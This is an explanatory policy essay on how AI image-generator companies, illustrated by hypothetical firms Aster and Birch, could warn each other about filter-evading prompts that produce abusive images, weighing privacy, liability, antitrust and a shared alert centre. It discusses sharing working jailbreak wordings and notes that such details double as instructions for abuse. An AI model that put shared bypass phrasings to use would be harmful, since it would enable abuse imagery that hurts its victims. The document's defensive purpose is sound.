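Birch needs six hours to build and test a filter of its own. Until then its tool produces 2,000 abusive pictures an hour. If Aster warns Birch at hour 20, the filter is ready at hour 26. If Birch first hears of the trend from a journalist at hour 44, the filter is ready at hour 50:

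```
with a warning at hour 20:  (26 − 24) × 2,000 = 4,000 pictures
without a warning:          (50 − 24) × 2,000 = 52,000 pictures
```

A warning at hour 10 would be better still, because Birch could finish its filter before the users arrived. But Aster's tool would not yet be fixed, so a leak would reveal a method that worked on it. Aster could reduce this risk by describing only the kind of abuse at first and sending the exact wording after the fix.

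| What Aster could send | To whom | What it would achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the trend, with search terms and the type of prompt | Birch, other image generators and the platforms | Birch can test its tool, and platforms know what to look for | Security: the details are also instructions for abuse |
| Fingerprints of the pictures | Platforms and, for images of children, Lantern and NCMEC | Platforms can catch copies | They don't help Birch recognise new pictures |
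| Details of the most active accounts | Birch and the platforms involved | Birch can check whether the same people are using its tool | Privacy law and the risk of punishing the wrong person |
| The fix: blocked phrases, test prompts or a filter | Birch and other image generators | Birch saves some of the six hours | Trade secrets, and a filter may work differently on another model |

The description is the most valuable item and the easiest to send. It does not need to include personal data or pictures of victims. Many of the requests to Grok used nearly identical phrases, so even a short list of these phrases could help Birch stop a large share of the early requests.

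Fingerprints would mostly help the platforms. Aster would need a special arrangement, like the one Meta has announced, to add any to StopNCII's database. US law already requires Aster to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC. Aster should never send the pictures themselves to Birch, because doing so could be a crime.

Account details need the most care. Lantern's rules are a reasonable model. Members may share a signal only if the law and their published terms allow it, and only if sharing is necessary and proportionate. When the suspected offender is a child, members take extra steps to verify the case and limit who receives the signal. Under similar rules, Aster would send details of a few persistent abusers and leave out everyone who tried the prompt once. Birch should then look for abuse on its own service before banning anyone, since people share computers and criminals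 use stolen accounts.

It is less clear which channel Aster would use. Aster can warn Birch through Lantern if the pictures show children and both companies are members. GIFCT, which Anthropic joined in 2025, deals with terrorism. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is probably too narrow, and Birch may not be a member. The 2024 election accord covered only elections, and its signatories promised only to explore ways of sharing signals. If the pictures are sexual fakes of adults, Aster might therefore have to write to a public email address, with no assurance that anyone at Birch would read the message that day.

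Lawyers at both companies could also delay a warning. Aster's may worry that victims will use it as evidence that the company's tool was unsafe, and Birch's that any failure to act after receiving it will look worse in court. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. An exchange could partly solve this by agreeing in advance what a warning admits, perhaps only that someone has seen a certain kind of prompt.

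### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on matters such as prices or output. Telling a rival that users are getting around filters with a particular wording is far from such an agreement. Aster and Birch would take a greater legal risk if they agreed not to offer photo editing until the spring, even to protect people. They can avoid most of the problem by exchanging facts about the abuse and deciding separately what to do. The Forum says it built its exchange to comply with antitrust law, the American term for competition law, and its limits on how members use information probably help.

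A dispute over a much broader kind of cooperation made warnings between AI companies a more sensitive subject in 2026. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, AP reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

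The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance seems sufficient for warnings about abuse. The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not the sharing of jailbreaks, but a cautious legal department may still insist on approving every message to a competitor. At hour 20 of an incident, a regulator's published example of a lawful warning would be more useful to Aster than a waiver that Congress might grant in a year or two.

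### The promise of shared alerts in Paris

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration known as the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies that day. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out one company, Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Google, Meta or xAI.

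The signatories of the Paris Call committed themselves to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and called rapid alerts essential, but the details are weaker. They recognised the value of sharing timely information, including between AI companies, about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm, and agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

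The Medicare breach fits this wording well, but a viral fake would fit only if it counted as an early sign of serious harm. Still, the signatories include Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters. If the signatories set up an alert system, these two would have good reason to ask that it also cover abusive images.

### The case for a standing centre

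One argument for a permanent centre is simple arithmetic. If 20 providers each want a direct contact at every other provider, they need 190 working relationships:

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

If AI companies warn one another through a shared centre, each company needs only one contact. The centre could also keep someone on duty at night, when a small company may have nobody to answer messages.

The existing schemes also divide incidents by type of harm, but abusers' activities don't always fit those divisions. Gilmour reports that investigators at GIFCT's member companies increasingly see extremists who also abuse children and spread their activity over several platforms, so that each company sees only a part. Lantern added a tag for sadistic exploitation in 2025 after noticing a similar overlap. A centre could pass one warning to everyone who needs it.

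Several groups have proposed that companies work together on security incidents. In August 2026 OpenAI and more than 130 companies called for a coordinated response effort, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. The same month an alliance of over 120 organisations published a plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Its draft principles include confidential reports, prompt notice to affected organisations and independent governance that no single company controls, according to Muncaster (2026) in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The exchange would also collect reports of near misses, which a security specialist quoted by Muncaster considers the most valuable because companies hardly ever publish them.

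Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A body set up to write standards would not necessarily answer urgent messages at night.

### The case against

Sending warnings through a centre adds a step that can be slow. GIFCT's board activated its protocol for the San Diego attack more than 20 hours after it happened. Aster could have phoned Birch in five minutes if it had the right number. A shared list of duty officers would provide that number and cost almost nothing.

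A central store of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for hackers. Sharing could spread one company's mistake to the others. If Aster wrongly named a photographer as an abuser and ten companies closed the photographer's accounts, there might be no obvious place to appeal. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effect on human rights, warned that legal pressure could lead companies to act on signals automatically, or discourage them from taking part.

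Governments may also want access. According to BSR, Lantern's members promise to refuse signals sent directly by officials, to challenge official attempts to access the database and to disclose any such attempt within 14 days. A centre that dealt with political fakes would need rules at least as strict, because otherwise a minister could have an embarrassing video passed to every large platform as an urgent threat.

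Too many warnings could make a centre useless even if nobody abuses it. Sending Birch 200 alerts a day, for example, would probably do less good than making one phone call. The Forum cautions that vague mandates produce messages nobody can act on, while the people who need a particular warning may never get it.

Most of these objections are weaker against a centre that only passes on warnings. It would not need to keep a list of suspects, store victims' pictures or decide what anyone must remove. Staff could check that a warning was genuine, send it to a named person at each affected company and record when that person opened it. Publishing those times after each incident would show whether the centre was faster than a phone call. The centre would still depend on companies such as X and xAI choosing to join.
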